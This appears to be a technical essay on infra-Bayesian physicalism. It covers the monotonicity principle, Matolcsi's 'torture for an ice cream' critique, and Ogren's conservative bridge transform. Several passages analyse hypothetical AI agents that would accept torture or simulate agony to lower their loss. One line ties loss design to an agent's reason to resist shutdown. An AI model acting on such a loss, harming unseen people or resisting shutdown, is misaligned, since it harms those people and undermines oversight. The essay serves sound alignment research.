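This would explain the conflict without showing that either side is mistaken, but it creates a problem for building an AI that serves people. If the AI is a physicalist and its users are not, it cannot adopt their preferences as they stand. In 2023 Kosoy proposed "transcartesian" agents as one way to explain or avoid the principle, and this idea addresses the problem.

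A transcartesian agent gives a special place in the universe to a reference agent, such as the AI's user, rather than to itself. Each of its hypotheses includes a function that maps a physical state to the user's history of actions and observations. The actions in that history must match the outputs of the user's program. The AI's loss can then depend directly on the user's history, and it can be higher for a long and painful life than for a short one.

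The derivation of the principle fails for this loss because moving mass to a smaller α leaves the physical state unchanged. The user's history is a function of that state, so Murphy can't make that history worse with the move. The loss may also have a part that depends on α, but that part must still be monotone.

The drawback is a longer description of the world, because each hypothesis must now specify how to find one particular person's observations in the physical state. Kosoy and Appel designed physicalism to avoid this kind of translation. The AI might favour the hypothesis that the user lives in a simulation, if that makes the translation simpler. Kosoy answers that the user would find the hypothesis just as convincing, so the two would still agree about the world.

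In its basic form, the proposal helps only with what happens to the user. A user could prefer death to torture, and the AI could act on that preference. But the agony of a stranger the user never meets is not part of the user's history. If that agony enters the loss through α, the principle still applies to it.

### Nobody can be sure that death is the end

Another defence in the 2021 article is that people who seem to prefer death to suffering may have a monotone loss and a belief about what follows death. An agent has never died before, so it has no experience of what follows. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to hypotheses in which apparent death is not the end.

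For example, suppose an agent gives a loss of 1 to true death and 0.9 to a life of torture, as the principle allows. It also gives probability q to hypotheses in which the universe continues its experiences after apparent death, with a loss of 0.2. The expected loss of apparent death is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q.

This is below 0.9 when q is more than 1/8, so an agent with a q above that would choose apparent death over torture even though true death is the worst outcome in its loss function. Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents, who can doubt that an apparent destruction of everything would be final.

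In discussion with readers, Kosoy mentioned the possibility that humans are not physicalists but might, after enough thought, come to believe in a simulator or deity who is a physicalist, and might be right to do so. She had first told the reader that her short answer was that she did not know, and she placed this possibility towards the "weird" end of a list of six.

The argument about death makes a preference depend on a belief that many people would consider irrelevant to it. If the agent in the example saw evidence that lowered q from 0.2 to 0.1, it would switch from choosing death to choosing torture. Yet a person convinced that death ends all experience may still prefer it to torture, and does not seem confused. The argument also doesn't help with the question of whether to create something. Suppose an agent could add an isolated world full of misery to a universe that is otherwise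 doing well. Nobody would have to die, so doubts about whether death is final would not matter, and the agent still could not count the new world as a loss.

### Endorsing the consequences

The remaining option is to accept these consequences as correct and the human intuitions against them as mistaken. Kosoy and Appel ranked this option last in 2021. To make it credible, someone would have to explain why a life of torment is not worse than no life.

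Kosoy offered one explanation in the discussion with readers, as the last and strangest item on her list. Suppose we read the minimum in L_phys as a theory of what a person should expect to experience, so that only the best-off future copy matters. Suppose also that there is always a "dead copy". If something worse than death happened to a person, their experience would go to the dead copy and whoever appeared to be suffering would have no experience at all, so hell would never be worse than death.

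This removes the conflict by denying that the person is suffering. A person's behaviour in agony gives the same evidence of experience whether or not the agony is worse than death, so the only reason to deny experience just in the worse-than-death cases is that the theory requires it. An argument that relies on the principle in this way can't also support it.

A reader of the article suggested an evolutionary explanation, which they called speculative. When our ancestors faced severe injury or danger, they had to put avoiding it above almost everything else, so evolution gave people an intense aversion to some kinds of suffering. That aversion can become so strong that a person prefers not to exist, although evolution would not have produced this preference in minds with unlimited computing power. This explanation could be true, but showing where a preference came from does not show that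 it is mistaken. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few people would give up that love after learning this.

Kosoy's conjecture that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type of mind may be a better argument for the principle. Infra-Bayesian physicalism was her best guess about what that type is. If she is right, human preferences that violate the principle might disappear as people come to understand themselves better. She repeated the conjecture in her review a year after publication, but also wrote there that every solution she knew of to the conflict between the principle and those preferences required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

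One can also accept the principle only for the time being. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel argued that studying agents that obey it was worthwhile because it might lead to a natural extension of the theory that allows other preferences, and if it did not, it would at least clarify what such a theory has to achieve. They listed finding ways around the principle among their open problems, and according to a note later added to the article, such ways appear to exist. They kept the principle because the easiest way to drop it breaks the theory's account of refinement.

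### Would an AI with this loss do harm?

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much it would matter if an AI obeyed the principle and its user did not. In their toy model, the user cares about the history of a grid of cells, as in the Game of Life. The AI learns the user's loss function and converts it into a monotone one by the method described earlier, which uses the most favourable history that the universe computes. They argued in 2021 that in all probable scenarios the outcome would be close to the best one for the user. The AI still tries to produce the history that the user wants, and usually has no reason to create others alongside it.

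They named two exceptions. In one, the AI has to choose between the destruction of everything and a future that the user considers even worse. The AI would never prefer destruction, although the user would. Kosoy and Appel replied that if only those options are left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. That may be true, but the AI's safety then depends on never reaching such a choice, and an AI with this loss has no reason to keep destruction available as a last resort.

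The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. Kosoy and Appel saw a motive for this when an AI must compromise between users. Suppose Alice and Bob could share a world in which each has a loss of 0.1. The AI could instead make a separate world for each of them, with a loss of 0 for its intended user. Alice's world, however, contains people just like Bob who suffer terribly. The AI measures Bob's loss by the most favourable history, the one in his own world, so it gives him a loss of 0 and prefers the separate worlds. Bob may think this is much worse than sharing.

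Kosoy and Appel thought the problems might be milder for AI systems that do not have to learn a user's loss function, such as systems trained to imitate people. They also warned that they could easily have overlooked other problems.

In discussion with readers, Kosoy gives a broader reason to expect little harm from the principle. The universe appears to be effectively finite, because its accelerating expansion limits how much any part of it can ever compute. An agent that values only good computations will therefore avoid wasting resources on bad ones, since every bad computation takes the place of a good one. This holds even though Murphy can always suppose that the bad computations are running anyway, because the agent must still use real resources to be sure that a good computation runs.

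This safeguard is weak because it weighs suffering only by the resources it uses, however severe the suffering is. Suppose a computer has room for 100 programs, and each happy life it runs lowers the AI's loss by 0.01. The AI also needs to complete a task that takes up three places if done harmlessly, or one if done by simulating a person in agony. Simulating the agony frees two places for happy lives, which lowers the loss by 0.02, so the AI chooses it. It would make the same choice if the agony were a thousand times worse. In an example from a later critic of infra-Bayesianism, the benefit is a single ice cream for a child, in exchange for a century of torture.

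Opportunity cost can give even less protection with the minimum that Kosoy and Appel use. Resources are valuable to the AI only as long as they can improve the most favourable history. Once that history is as good as it can be, running a second happy one does not lower the loss, so the AI has no reason to avoid using spare computing power to run a history full of suffering.

Replying to the critic in 2023, Kosoy said she was suggesting directions for research, not proposing to build a powerful autonomous AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to mind. Researchers, she said, were not close to being confident enough in any such assumptions to do that. She also said the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes that assumption because of how it makes hypotheses behave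 under refinement. She conjectured that this behaviour is important for learning, but said nobody yet knew whether it was necessary.

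## The argument that worst-case reasoning is at fault

Kosoy and Appel derive the monotonicity principle from the bridge transform, but David Matolcsi, the critic who came up with the ice cream example, thinks the problem starts earlier, so a different bridge transform might not remove it. Matolcsi has a background in pure mathematics and spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism on a research fellowship, with Kosoy as his mentor. In a February 2023 review, he wrote that the principle was "baked very deeply into the framework" of infra-Bayesian physicalism, and that he basically considered the framework a failure because of it. Two months later, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argued that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle even without physicalism, if one adds an assumption about copies that many people already accept.

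### Torture for an ice cream

An agent can create a new person and torture them for a hundred years. If it does, a child gets an ice cream. Matolcsi argues that an infra-Bayesian agent would accept this deal, and his argument has three premises:

1. The agent chooses by the worst-case rule.
2. Nothing the agent knows limits what the unobserved parts of the universe contain.
3. When identical copies of a person suffer in exactly the same way, the total badness grows more slowly than the number of copies.

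If nothing limits the unobserved parts of the universe, they may already contain a vast number of copies of the person the agent would create, all suffering the same torture. Matolcsi imagines them inside quarks, where nobody has looked. An agent that follows the worst-case rule plans as if these copies exist, so one more adds very little badness. The ice cream is good, so the worst case is that no hidden copy of that child is eating the same ice cream anywhere. The agent therefore counts the ice cream's full value and takes the deal.

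The argument also assumes that the agent cares about things it will never observe, a premise Matolcsi does not list. A cartesian agent values only what it observes, so suffering inside a quark makes no difference to it. The argument therefore applies only once the theory is extended to agents that value unobserved things. Physicalism is one such extension, but the same argument applies to any other that keeps the three premises. Matolcsi's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. The principle isn't peculiar to physicalism, though it doesn't follow from the worst-case rule alone.

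### Are two copies twice as bad as one?

Matolcsi defends the premise about copies using the example of a simulated person. Running a perfect simulation of someone's torture on two computers does not seem twice as bad to him as running it on one. Like Kosoy, he considers a computer that does every step twice. He also considers a computer with thicker wires, and he finds it hard to believe that either would double the suffering. He feels much the same about flesh-and-blood clones with identical memories and thoughts. The badness might stop growing after the first copy, or it might grow with the logarithm or the square root of the number of copies.

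Kosoy takes the strictest of these views, since an exact duplicate changes nothing in infra-Bayesian physicalism. She has allowed a possible exception for copies that matter indirectly, for example as parts of a single, more complex computation.

One reader of the essay disagreed and thought that copies should keep their full value. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, an AI that wants to fill the universe with good lives will start with the best ones, create every version that differs enough to count, then move on to slightly less good lives, and so on. Matolcsi preferred this to a universe full of copies of one ideal life, but he admitted that such an AI might torture some people so that others could have positive experiences that nobody had had before. He guessed that a large enough negative value for suffering would probably prevent this, but an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle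 can't have one. In his February review, he gave the example of an AI that has already simulated most ordinary pleasures and might want to simulate the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber. Without a negative value for suffering, the torture would not count against doing so.

### How many hidden copies does it take?

Suppose n identical copies of the tortured person together have a utility of −100√n, so the first copy lowers utility by 100. The ice cream adds 1. Murphy can hide up to N copies in places the agent can't observe.

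Whatever the agent does, Murphy hides all N. Refusing the deal is then worth −100√N, and accepting it is worth −100√(N + 1) + 1. The extra torture therefore costs

100(√(N + 1) − √N), which is about 50/√N when N is large.

The agent accepts when this is less than 1, which happens once N reaches 2,500. The table compares the square root with three other ways of counting copies, each scaled so that the first copy costs 100.

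| Hidden copies (N) | Cost of one more copy if every copy counts in full | If badness grows with the square root | If badness grows with the logarithm | If only the first copy counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 41.4 | 58.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.99 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 100 | just under 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the logarithm, the agent accepts if Murphy hides at least 143 copies. If only the first copy counts, one hidden copy is enough for the agent to accept. If every copy counts in full, the agent refuses no matter how many copies Murphy hides.

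Making the torture worse does not change the outcome if Murphy can hide any number of copies. With the square root, torture that is a thousand times worse raises the threshold from 2,500 hidden copies to 2.5 billion, and Murphy can hide that many too. The agent would also refuse to give up the ice cream to end one person's torture once there were 2,500 hidden copies, because it would be weighing the same two quantities.

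The argument works only if the average badness per copy falls towards zero as the number of copies grows, which is a fairly strong premise. If n copies have a badness of 50n + 50√n, for example, the first copy adds 100 and later ones add less, but every copy adds at least 50, so the agent always refuses. Someone who thinks the thousandth copy is half as bad as the first therefore doesn't have to accept Matolcsi's conclusion.

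His conclusion also differs slightly from the monotonicity principle. With the square root, the loss from another copy gets very small but never reaches zero, so the agent would not torture anyone for nothing. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent is either indifferent to another copy or prefers to add it. Among the views in the table, only the one on which nothing after the first copy counts gives this result, which is the view built into infra-Bayesian physicalism.

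### Can the agent count every copy in full?

Matolcsi notes that giving every copy its full weight can patch the problem, although infra-Bayesian physicalism would then need reworking. He thinks the need for such a patch would still suggest a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism, because a good decision theory should work for people who value copies as he does.

The patch also has a problem that he does not discuss. If badness grows by 100 with every copy and Murphy can hide any number of copies, the worst case is infinitely bad whether the agent accepts or refuses, so the worst-case rule can't compare the two acts. Infra-Bayesian theory avoids such infinities by bounding utilities, and Kosoy has said that physicalist losses should be bounded too. But if losses are bounded, an unlimited number of hidden copies already makes the worst case as bad as possible, and one more copy makes it no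 worse.

Counting every copy in full therefore protects the agent only if the number of hidden copies is limited. In that case, the torture counts as a loss of 100 and the agent refuses. Otherwise, the bound on utility has the same effect as Matolcsi's premise about copies, even for someone who rejects that premise.

### Would a Bayesian take the deal?

A Bayesian may also believe that the universe is enormous and contains many copies of everything. If each extra copy matters less than the last, this Bayesian cares little about one more victim. Matolcsi answers that the ice cream then loses value too. He sees no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, so he would still refuse the deal. An infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, assumes that the quarks are full of torture and contain no ice cream.

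Suppose m identical children with identical ice creams have a total utility of √m, so the first is still worth 1.

| Hidden copies | Cost of the torture | Gain from the ice cream | Takes the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of either | 100 | 1 | No |
| 10,000 of each, as an even-handed Bayesian might expect | 0.50 | 0.005 | No |
| 10,000 of the torture and none of the ice cream, as Murphy would choose | 0.50 | 1 | Yes |

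If the hidden numbers are equal, the torture is 100 times as bad as the ice cream is good, however large the universe is. A Bayesian who is unsure of the universe's size therefore refuses, because every case they average over favours refusing.

An infra-Bayesian could object that the Bayesian has no evidence for equal numbers either, since an agent has no trustworthy probability for what a quark contains. But the Bayesian doesn't need precise probabilities to refuse the deal. When the hidden numbers are large, the deal becomes attractive only if hidden torture is more than 10,000 times as common as hidden ice cream. A rough guess that the two are within a factor of 10,000 of each other is therefore enough to refuse, but the worst-case rule gives such a guess no weight unless it is part of a hypothesis.

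This comparison is the best evidence that worst-case reasoning is at fault, because the agent's values and the size of the universe stay the same and only the treatment of uncertainty changes. It does not settle how to reason about infinite universes, which Matolcsi says still confuse him and cause trouble for every utilitarian theory. He claims only that infra-Bayesianism handles them less gracefully than the other theories do.

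The problem with copies also makes Matolcsi sceptical of Kosoy's conjecture about advanced minds. He doubts that well-optimised agents would use worst-case reasoning at all.

### What Murphy cannot change

An infra-Bayesian agent that values a chair has the usual reason not to break it, because it believes the chair would otherwise remain whole. It learns this from experience. It observes that the chair is intact, although Murphy would have broken it if he could, and such observations favour hypotheses on which some law keeps chairs intact. The argument therefore goes too far if it concludes that the agent would destroy everything around it, on the grounds that any damage it does is better than what it expects anyway.

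The same goes for people the agent can see. If it has learned that a healthy neighbour will probably be healthy tomorrow, it does not plan as if that neighbour were about to suffer. This protection does not apply in the argument about copies, which relies on places the agent never observes, where nothing it sees can show that Murphy has held back.

Another reader of Matolcsi's essay criticised the agent's pessimism more generally. The reader thought pessimism was justified in most everyday situations, because people's surroundings are already well ordered. Random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make it worse. But some situations are worse than random. Someone who deliberately answers every question wrong on a test with five options per question scores 0, while random guessing would score about 20%. A meteorite shower would improve a minefield by setting off some of the mines.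 The reader argued that an infra-Bayesian agent would get such cases exactly wrong. In a place designed to maximise suffering, the agent would expect sabotage to make things worse, when it would probably help.

This goes too far for the same reason as the prediction about the chair. An agent that has learned how mines work can predict what a meteorite will do to them. If it knows nothing about the effects of sabotage, it will indeed expect no benefit from it, and may leave a terrible place alone when a Bayesian would act. But the worse the place already is, the less Murphy can worsen it, and if it is as bad as possible, the agent risks nothing by trying.

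### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. She was rejecting the premise that nothing limits the unobserved parts of the universe, but she kept the worst-case rule. She could hardly object to the premise about copies, since her own theory gives no weight to any copy after the first.

Her reply is logically correct. If the agent knows a law that allows at most 100 hidden copies, then with the square root the torture causes a loss of about 5, and the agent refuses. Kosoy's own view of copies requires a stricter law. If only the first copy counts, the torture causes no loss under a law that allows even one hidden copy, so the agent needs a law that rules out hidden copies.

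But the agent does not need to be sure of that law, because it averages across its hypotheses. Suppose that only the first copy counts, and that the agent assigns 2% probability to a hypothesis with no hidden copies and 98% to one that allows any number of them. The torture causes a loss of 100 under the first hypothesis and none under the second, so the average loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The ice cream is worth only 1 under both, so the agent refuses.

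The agent refuses Matolcsi's deal if it assigns a probability above 1% to a universe without hidden copies. The severity of the torture now also matters. If the torture is a thousand times worse, the agent refuses even at a probability of 1 in 50,000. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent that cared about unseen people would therefore accept the deal only if it had almost completely ruled out such a universe.

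Observation will not raise that probability much, because hidden copies leave no trace for the agent to find. It has to come mainly from the agent's prior. A simple law might supply it by covering places the agent can't see as well as those it can, just as a law about chairs covers chairs in locked rooms. Matolcsi doubts that such simple laws would be enough in practice. He suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent needs laws about as unfeasibly detailed as a Bayesian's hypotheses to do well.

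A physicalist agent can't use this solution, whatever its prior. After the bridge transform, every hypothesis allows for the possibility that every computation runs, so the agent has no hypothesis that rules out hidden torture to which it could assign even 1% probability. For the agent to keep the worst-case rule and still refuse the deal, the theory must allow hypotheses that the original bridge transform cannot produce.

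## The proposal to change what counts as a hypothesis

The original bridge transform admits every contribution that passes its tests, so it always leaves open the possibility that the universe runs everything. An obvious remedy is to keep only the contributions that realise as little as the tests allow. Kosoy and Appel considered this in 2021, and it was the only response on their list that drops the monotonicity principle. They called it a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" and set it aside because it makes the theory behave badly under refinement.

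Kosoy later sketched a fuller version of the idea in a short forum comment. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, April 2025) presents that version with proofs and credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The 2021 remedy changed only the last step of a calculation. The later version starts with a new definition of a hypothesis and builds a transform that provably produces exactly the beliefs that meet the definition.

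### Two conditions on a belief

Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses were beliefs about outputs and physical states, which the bridge transform turned into beliefs about realised facts. But an agent's loss depends only on the pair (y, α), so one can also ask directly which beliefs about such pairs make sense. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution H over these pairs that meets two conditions:

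- **Support:** every member of H puts mass only on pairs in which y belongs to α.
- **Relabelling:** for every member h and every function s from Γ to Γ, χ s∗h also belongs to H.

These are the tests from the original bridge transform with the physical state left out. As before, s∗ replaces each output y with s(y), and χ deletes any mass whose new output lies outside its α.

Suppose there is only one program, and it returns 1, 2 or 3, so Γ = {1, 2, 3}. The support condition excludes the pair (3, {1, 2}), because there the true output is 3 but only 1 and 2 are compatible with the physical world.

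The relabelling condition prevents a belief from fixing the value of an output that nothing computes. Suppose H contains the contribution that puts all its mass on output 1 with α = {1, 2, 3}. Nothing in the physical world then depends on the output, so the agent could not have learned that it is 1. Relabelling 1 as 2 or as 3 gives a contribution with the same α and all its mass on the new output, and H must contain both of these contributions too.

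| H contains certainty of | The relabelling condition also requires | The original theory would require in addition |
|---|---|---|
| output 1, α = {1, 2, 3} | outputs 2 and 3, each with α = {1, 2, 3} | all nine pairs with a smaller α |
| output 1, α = {1, 2} | output 2, α = {1, 2} | output 1 with α = {1}, and output 2 with α = {2} |
| output 1, α = {1} | nothing | nothing |

In the last row, something in the universe has computed the output, so the agent may be certain of it. Likewise, with the calculator, an agent can know that 7×9 is 63 only if something in the universe computes it.

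Members that divide their mass between different sets α fall between these cases. Suppose h has output 1 throughout, with 0.4 of its mass on α = {1} and 0.6 on α = {1, 2, 3}. Relabelling 1 as 2 deletes the 0.4 and leaves the 0.6, so H must contain a contribution with a mass of 0.6 on output 2, but need not contain one with more. The belief can therefore favour output 1 over output 2, but only to the extent that something computes the output.

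The new definition drops the original theory's requirement that a belief that allows the universe to run nothing must also allow it to run anything (right-hand column of the table). A computationalist hypothesis can consist of just the three pairs with α = {1, 2, 3}, their mixtures, and everything smaller. Under that hypothesis, the universe does not run the program.

Ogren's Proposition 1 connects the definition to the original transform. Kosoy and Appel put almost no restrictions on what counts as a physical state, so α, the list of realised facts, can itself serve as one. Applying Br to H then gives triples (y, α′, α), where α is the physical state and α′ is the set of facts that the transform counts as realised. By the proposition, H is a computationalist hypothesis exactly when it meets the support condition and Br(H) contains every member of H with α′ equal to α. Relabelling the outputs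 before copying α gives the same result as relabelling them afterwards, so the test that Br applies to these copies is the relabelling condition.

The 2021 theory had a stricter requirement, that this procedure leave its beliefs about realised facts unchanged. Since Br always adds the cases in which the universe runs more, a belief could meet this requirement only if it already contained those cases. The new definition allows Br to add them without requiring H to contain them.

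### Building the conservative bridge transform

Physicists do not write their theories as beliefs about pairs (y, α), so the agent still needs a way to get from a belief Θ about outputs and physical states to a computationalist hypothesis. The conservative bridge transform CBr(Θ) does this in four steps:

1. Apply the original transform to get Br(Θ), and find its maximal elements in the information order.
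2. Apply every relabelling s to each maximal element, and delete any mass that lands outside its α.
3. Add all mixtures of the results, and all limits of such mixtures.
4. Add every contribution that is smaller in the natural order.

An element of Br(Θ) is maximal if adding mass to it, or moving any of its mass to a larger α, would make it fail one of the tests. For the faulty lamp, Br(Θ) contains the contribution under which the output is 0 and the universe certainly runs the program, with 0.65 on "lamp off" and 0.35 on "lamp on". This is not maximal, because 0.70 of its mass can move from α = {0} to α = {0, 1}. Moving it gives the contribution from the earlier table, under which the universe runs the program with probability 0.3, the lowest the tests allow.

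If someone has unplugged the lamp, all the mass can move and the program does not run. Kosoy describes the transform as an assumption that a program does not run unless the belief contains a reason it must.

The 2021 remedy took mixtures of the maximal elements directly, which can break the relabelling condition. Suppose a program returns 1, 2 or 3. A lamp is certainly off if the output is 1, and off half the time if it is 2 or 3. To consider the case where the lamp is off, the agent keeps only the members of its belief that put no mass on "on". Output 1 can then have mass up to 1, but outputs 2 and 3 can have at most 1/2 each.

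One maximal element has output 1 throughout, with half its mass on α = {1, 2} and half on α = {1, 3}. Relabelling output 1 as 2 deletes the half on {1, 3} and leaves mass 1/2 on output 2 with α = {1, 2}. No maximal element puts mass on output 2 with α = {1, 2}, because the limit for output 2 is no higher than the limits for outputs 1 and 3, so any mass on output 2 can move to α = {1, 2, 3}. The mixtures of maximal elements therefore lack a contribution that the relabelling condition requires, and step 2 adds it.

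The last two steps turn the collection into an ultracontribution. Step 4 uses only the natural order, because using the information order would bring back everything that step 1 left out, along with the monotonicity principle.

### Does the transform match the definition?

Ogren's Proposition 2, one of three results that answer this, shows that dropping the physical state from CBr(Θ) always leaves a computationalist hypothesis. The support condition holds because no step puts mass on an output outside its α. For the relabelling condition, the proof starts with the set produced by step 2 and checks that the later steps preserve it. They do because relabelling a mixture gives the same mixture of the relabelled parts, relabelling a convergent sequence gives another convergent sequence, and relabelling a smaller contribution gives a smaller result.

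Ogren also treats the set produced by step 2 as already meeting the relabelling condition, which is not quite right. In the example with the lamp off, relabelling 1 as 2 and then 2 as 1 leaves a mass of 1/2 on output 1 with α = {1, 2}. No single relabelling of a maximal element gives exactly this result. But two relabellings in a row never leave more mass at any point than the combined relabelling would, so step 4 adds whatever is missing and the proposition still holds.

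Proposition 3 shows that the conservative transform leaves any computationalist hypothesis H unchanged. Take the realised facts α as the physical state again, and let α′ be the set the transform infers. If α′ contained an output that α rules out, relabelling the true output as that one would produce a pair that H cannot contain. So α′ lies within α. If α′ were strictly smaller, Proposition 1 would allow α to replace it, so the contribution would not be maximal. Every maximal element therefore has α′ equal to α. The remaining steps add only relabellings, mixtures and smaller contributions, all of which H already contains.

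It follows that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis (Corollary 1), including those on which certain programs do not run. Unlike the original transform, it therefore imposes no restriction beyond the two conditions. But the proof uses an artificial description of the world, in which the physical state is the list of realised facts, so it doesn't show that every hypothesis comes from a recognisable theory of physics.

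### Programs that depend on one another

If a hypothesis can leave some programs unrun, its choice of which ones might be incoherent. Suppose a machine will simulate a person if and only if a certain very large number is prime. It would make little sense to believe that the universe runs the simulation but never checks whether the number is prime.

Proposition 4 rules this out. Suppose α left both answers to the primality question open. By the relabelling condition, the hypothesis would contain "prime" with this α and "not prime" with the same α. But α alone determines whether the universe runs the simulation, so the simulation would run in both cases or in neither, which contradicts the assumption about the machine. So α must settle the question, and since the test has only two possible outputs, the universe runs the test. If a program has three possible outputs and the machine checks for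 only one of them, α must settle whether the program returns that one but can leave the other two open.

Kosoy points out another consequence: if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs one exactly when it runs the other. The proof is similar. Every element of α has to be a possible truth, so the two programs have the same output in each element, and if α fixes the output of one, it fixes the output of the other.

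Propositions 5 to 7 show that the intersection of any family of computationalist hypotheses, the convex hull of two of them, and a finite mixture of them are all computationalist hypotheses. In a finite mixture, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages them, as it does with its prior. The relabelling condition holds for an intersection because a contribution that belongs to every hypothesis in the family still belongs to all of them after relabelling. It holds for convex hulls and mixtures because relabelling a weighted average gives the weighted average of the relabelled parts. Most of the work in those proofs is showing that the result is still an ultracontribution.

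An intersection combines constraints, so if one hypothesis constrains stars and another constrains cells, their intersection constrains both. Contradictory hypotheses also have an intersection, though it may contain only the contribution with no mass. The convex hull lets Murphy choose between the hypotheses. According to Kosoy, intersections and hulls could take an agent outside the class of hypotheses that the 2021 theory allowed. Ogren counts all these properties as weak evidence that the new definition is natural. The evidence does seem weak, since most of the properties follow from the relabelling operation being linear. Proposition 4 is better evidence, because it matches a judgement about machines that people would make without knowing the definition.

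### Acting on a wish for less

Under the original transform, an agent that wanted the program connected to the faulty lamp not to run was indifferent between its three acts. Under the proposed change, it is no longer indifferent. As before, the loss is 1 if that program runs and 0 otherwise.

| Act | Worst expected loss if running is good (either transform) | Worst expected loss if running is bad (original transform) | Worst expected loss if running is bad (conservative transform) |
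|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Repair the wire | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the conservative transform, the agent unplugs the lamp. If the program amounts to a person in agony, the agent can now prefer a universe that does not run it.

Both transforms give the same values in the "running is good" column, and they agree for every loss that obeys the monotonicity principle. CBr(Θ) lies inside Br(Θ), because relabelling a contribution that passes the tests gives another that passes them. It also contains all the maximal elements of Br(Θ). The expected value of a monotone loss is highest on one of these maximal elements, since moving mass to a larger α never lowers it. So for a given belief about outputs and physics, an agent that already obeyed the principle evaluates its acts as it did before, and only agents with other preferences behave differently.

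Probabilities also start to affect the expected loss. The agent was 99% sure that someone had unplugged the lamp and gave the remaining 1% to a repaired wire. If running is bad, its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The new definitions allow an agent to disvalue a computation only while it has Knightian uncertainty about the computation's output. If the agent instead gives each output an ordinary probability of 1/2, the program counts as running even with the lamp unplugged, as it did under the original transform, and the worst expected loss is 1 for all three acts. The same happens if the agent already knows the output.

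Matolcsi's deal is a harder test. Suppose only the first copy of a tortured person counts, so that the torture lowers utility by 100, and the ice cream adds 1. If nothing in a description of the world depends on the torture program unless the agent runs it, the conservative transform gives a hypothesis on which refusing the deal leaves the program unrun and accepting it loses the full 100. A physicalist agent now refuses if it gives such a hypothesis a probability above 1%, as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent already did.

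The new definition still allows the belief that worried Matolcsi. By Proposition 6, the convex hull of a hypothesis with hidden torture and one without it is also a computationalist hypothesis. Under that hull, Murphy supplies the torture whatever the agent does, so only the ice cream affects the agent's choice. The new definition makes a sensible refusal possible, but an agent whose prior gives nearly all its weight to hypotheses like this would still take the deal.

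An agent may also do harm in the course of thinking, which is usually called mindcrime. To predict how someone would respond to torture, an AI could simulate the person in full detail, and by the theory's own standard the simulation is a person being tortured. Ogren argues that a physicalist agent avoids mindcrime without any special rule, because it cares about which computations run, wherever they run, including in its own memory. The agent can use rules of thumb that narrow the possible outputs without settling on one, so α still contains several and the program does not fully run. This argument requires dropping the monotonicity principle, since a monotone agent cannot count the simulation as a loss. Ogren also warns that too strong an aversion to mindcrime might interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent may need to disregard what happens on one trusted computer.

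### An agent with several copies

Ogren says that the monotonicity requirement had limited Kosoy and Appel's article to selfish agents that care only about their best-off copy, and that many other loss functions are now possible. The requirement was slightly less restrictive than that, because Kosoy had already allowed an agent to add up values across its experiences, but it did prevent the agent from counting an additional copy as a harm.

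The example of two-day lives shows the difference. A life has a loss of 0 if both days are pleasant and 1 if both are painful.

| What the universe runs | Loss of the best-off copy | Average over distinct lives | Loss of the worst-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy with two pleasant days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, and a copy with two painful days | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, and an exact duplicate of the painful copy | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

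The average rule and the worst-off rule both violate the monotonicity principle, because the loss rises when the universe starts to run the painful life. An agent with either loss can act to prevent that life. It can also treat death as better than continued suffering, which the principle ruled out. If a designer gives death a loss of 0.6, the agent prefers death to any continuation with a higher expected loss, and has less reason to resist being shut down.

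As the last row shows, an exact duplicate still adds nothing, which is why the average is over distinct lives. Neither the old theory nor the new one can express the view that two people suffering identically is twice as bad as one. The new theory also gives no reason to prefer any of the three columns over the others. The monotonicity principle at least narrowed the choice, and without it the designer needs other reasons to prefer one rule.

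### How secure are the new definitions?

Like the original transform and the definition of a computationalist hypothesis, the conservative transform uses every function from Γ to Γ as a relabelling. This is questionable because an element of Γ normally assigns an output to each program on a list, and an arbitrary function can ignore that structure. It might, for instance, change the result of 7×9 only when some unrelated number is prime. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the 2021 theory to an agent making quantum measurements, says that using every function does not feel "fully principled".

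The article's results rely mainly on the fact that, for any two elements of Γ, some relabelling turns one into the other, so they might still hold under a narrower definition. Among the new results, the table for Γ = {1, 2, 3} and the proof of Proposition 4 would also hold, because they need only the relabellings that send every element of Γ to the same element. The conservative transform is more likely to change, because fewer relabellings would mean fewer tests. More contributions would then pass, and different ones might be maximal, so the transform could imply that different programs run.

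Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Such a list might show that one of the existing definitions is correct, or lead to a better one.

Ogren also suggests redoing the work on quantum mechanics without the monotonicity principle. In that work, an agent records its observations on a memory tape and can ask whether the universe runs a copy of it that has seen a particular sequence. Under the original transform, the highest probability that such a copy exists is always 1, however unlikely the sequence, because a more detailed description of the world could always include such a copy. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore studies the highest probability that no such copy exists, and bounds it by functions of the probability that standard quantum mechanics gives to the observations. With the conservative transform,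 the probability that a copy exists could also be informative.

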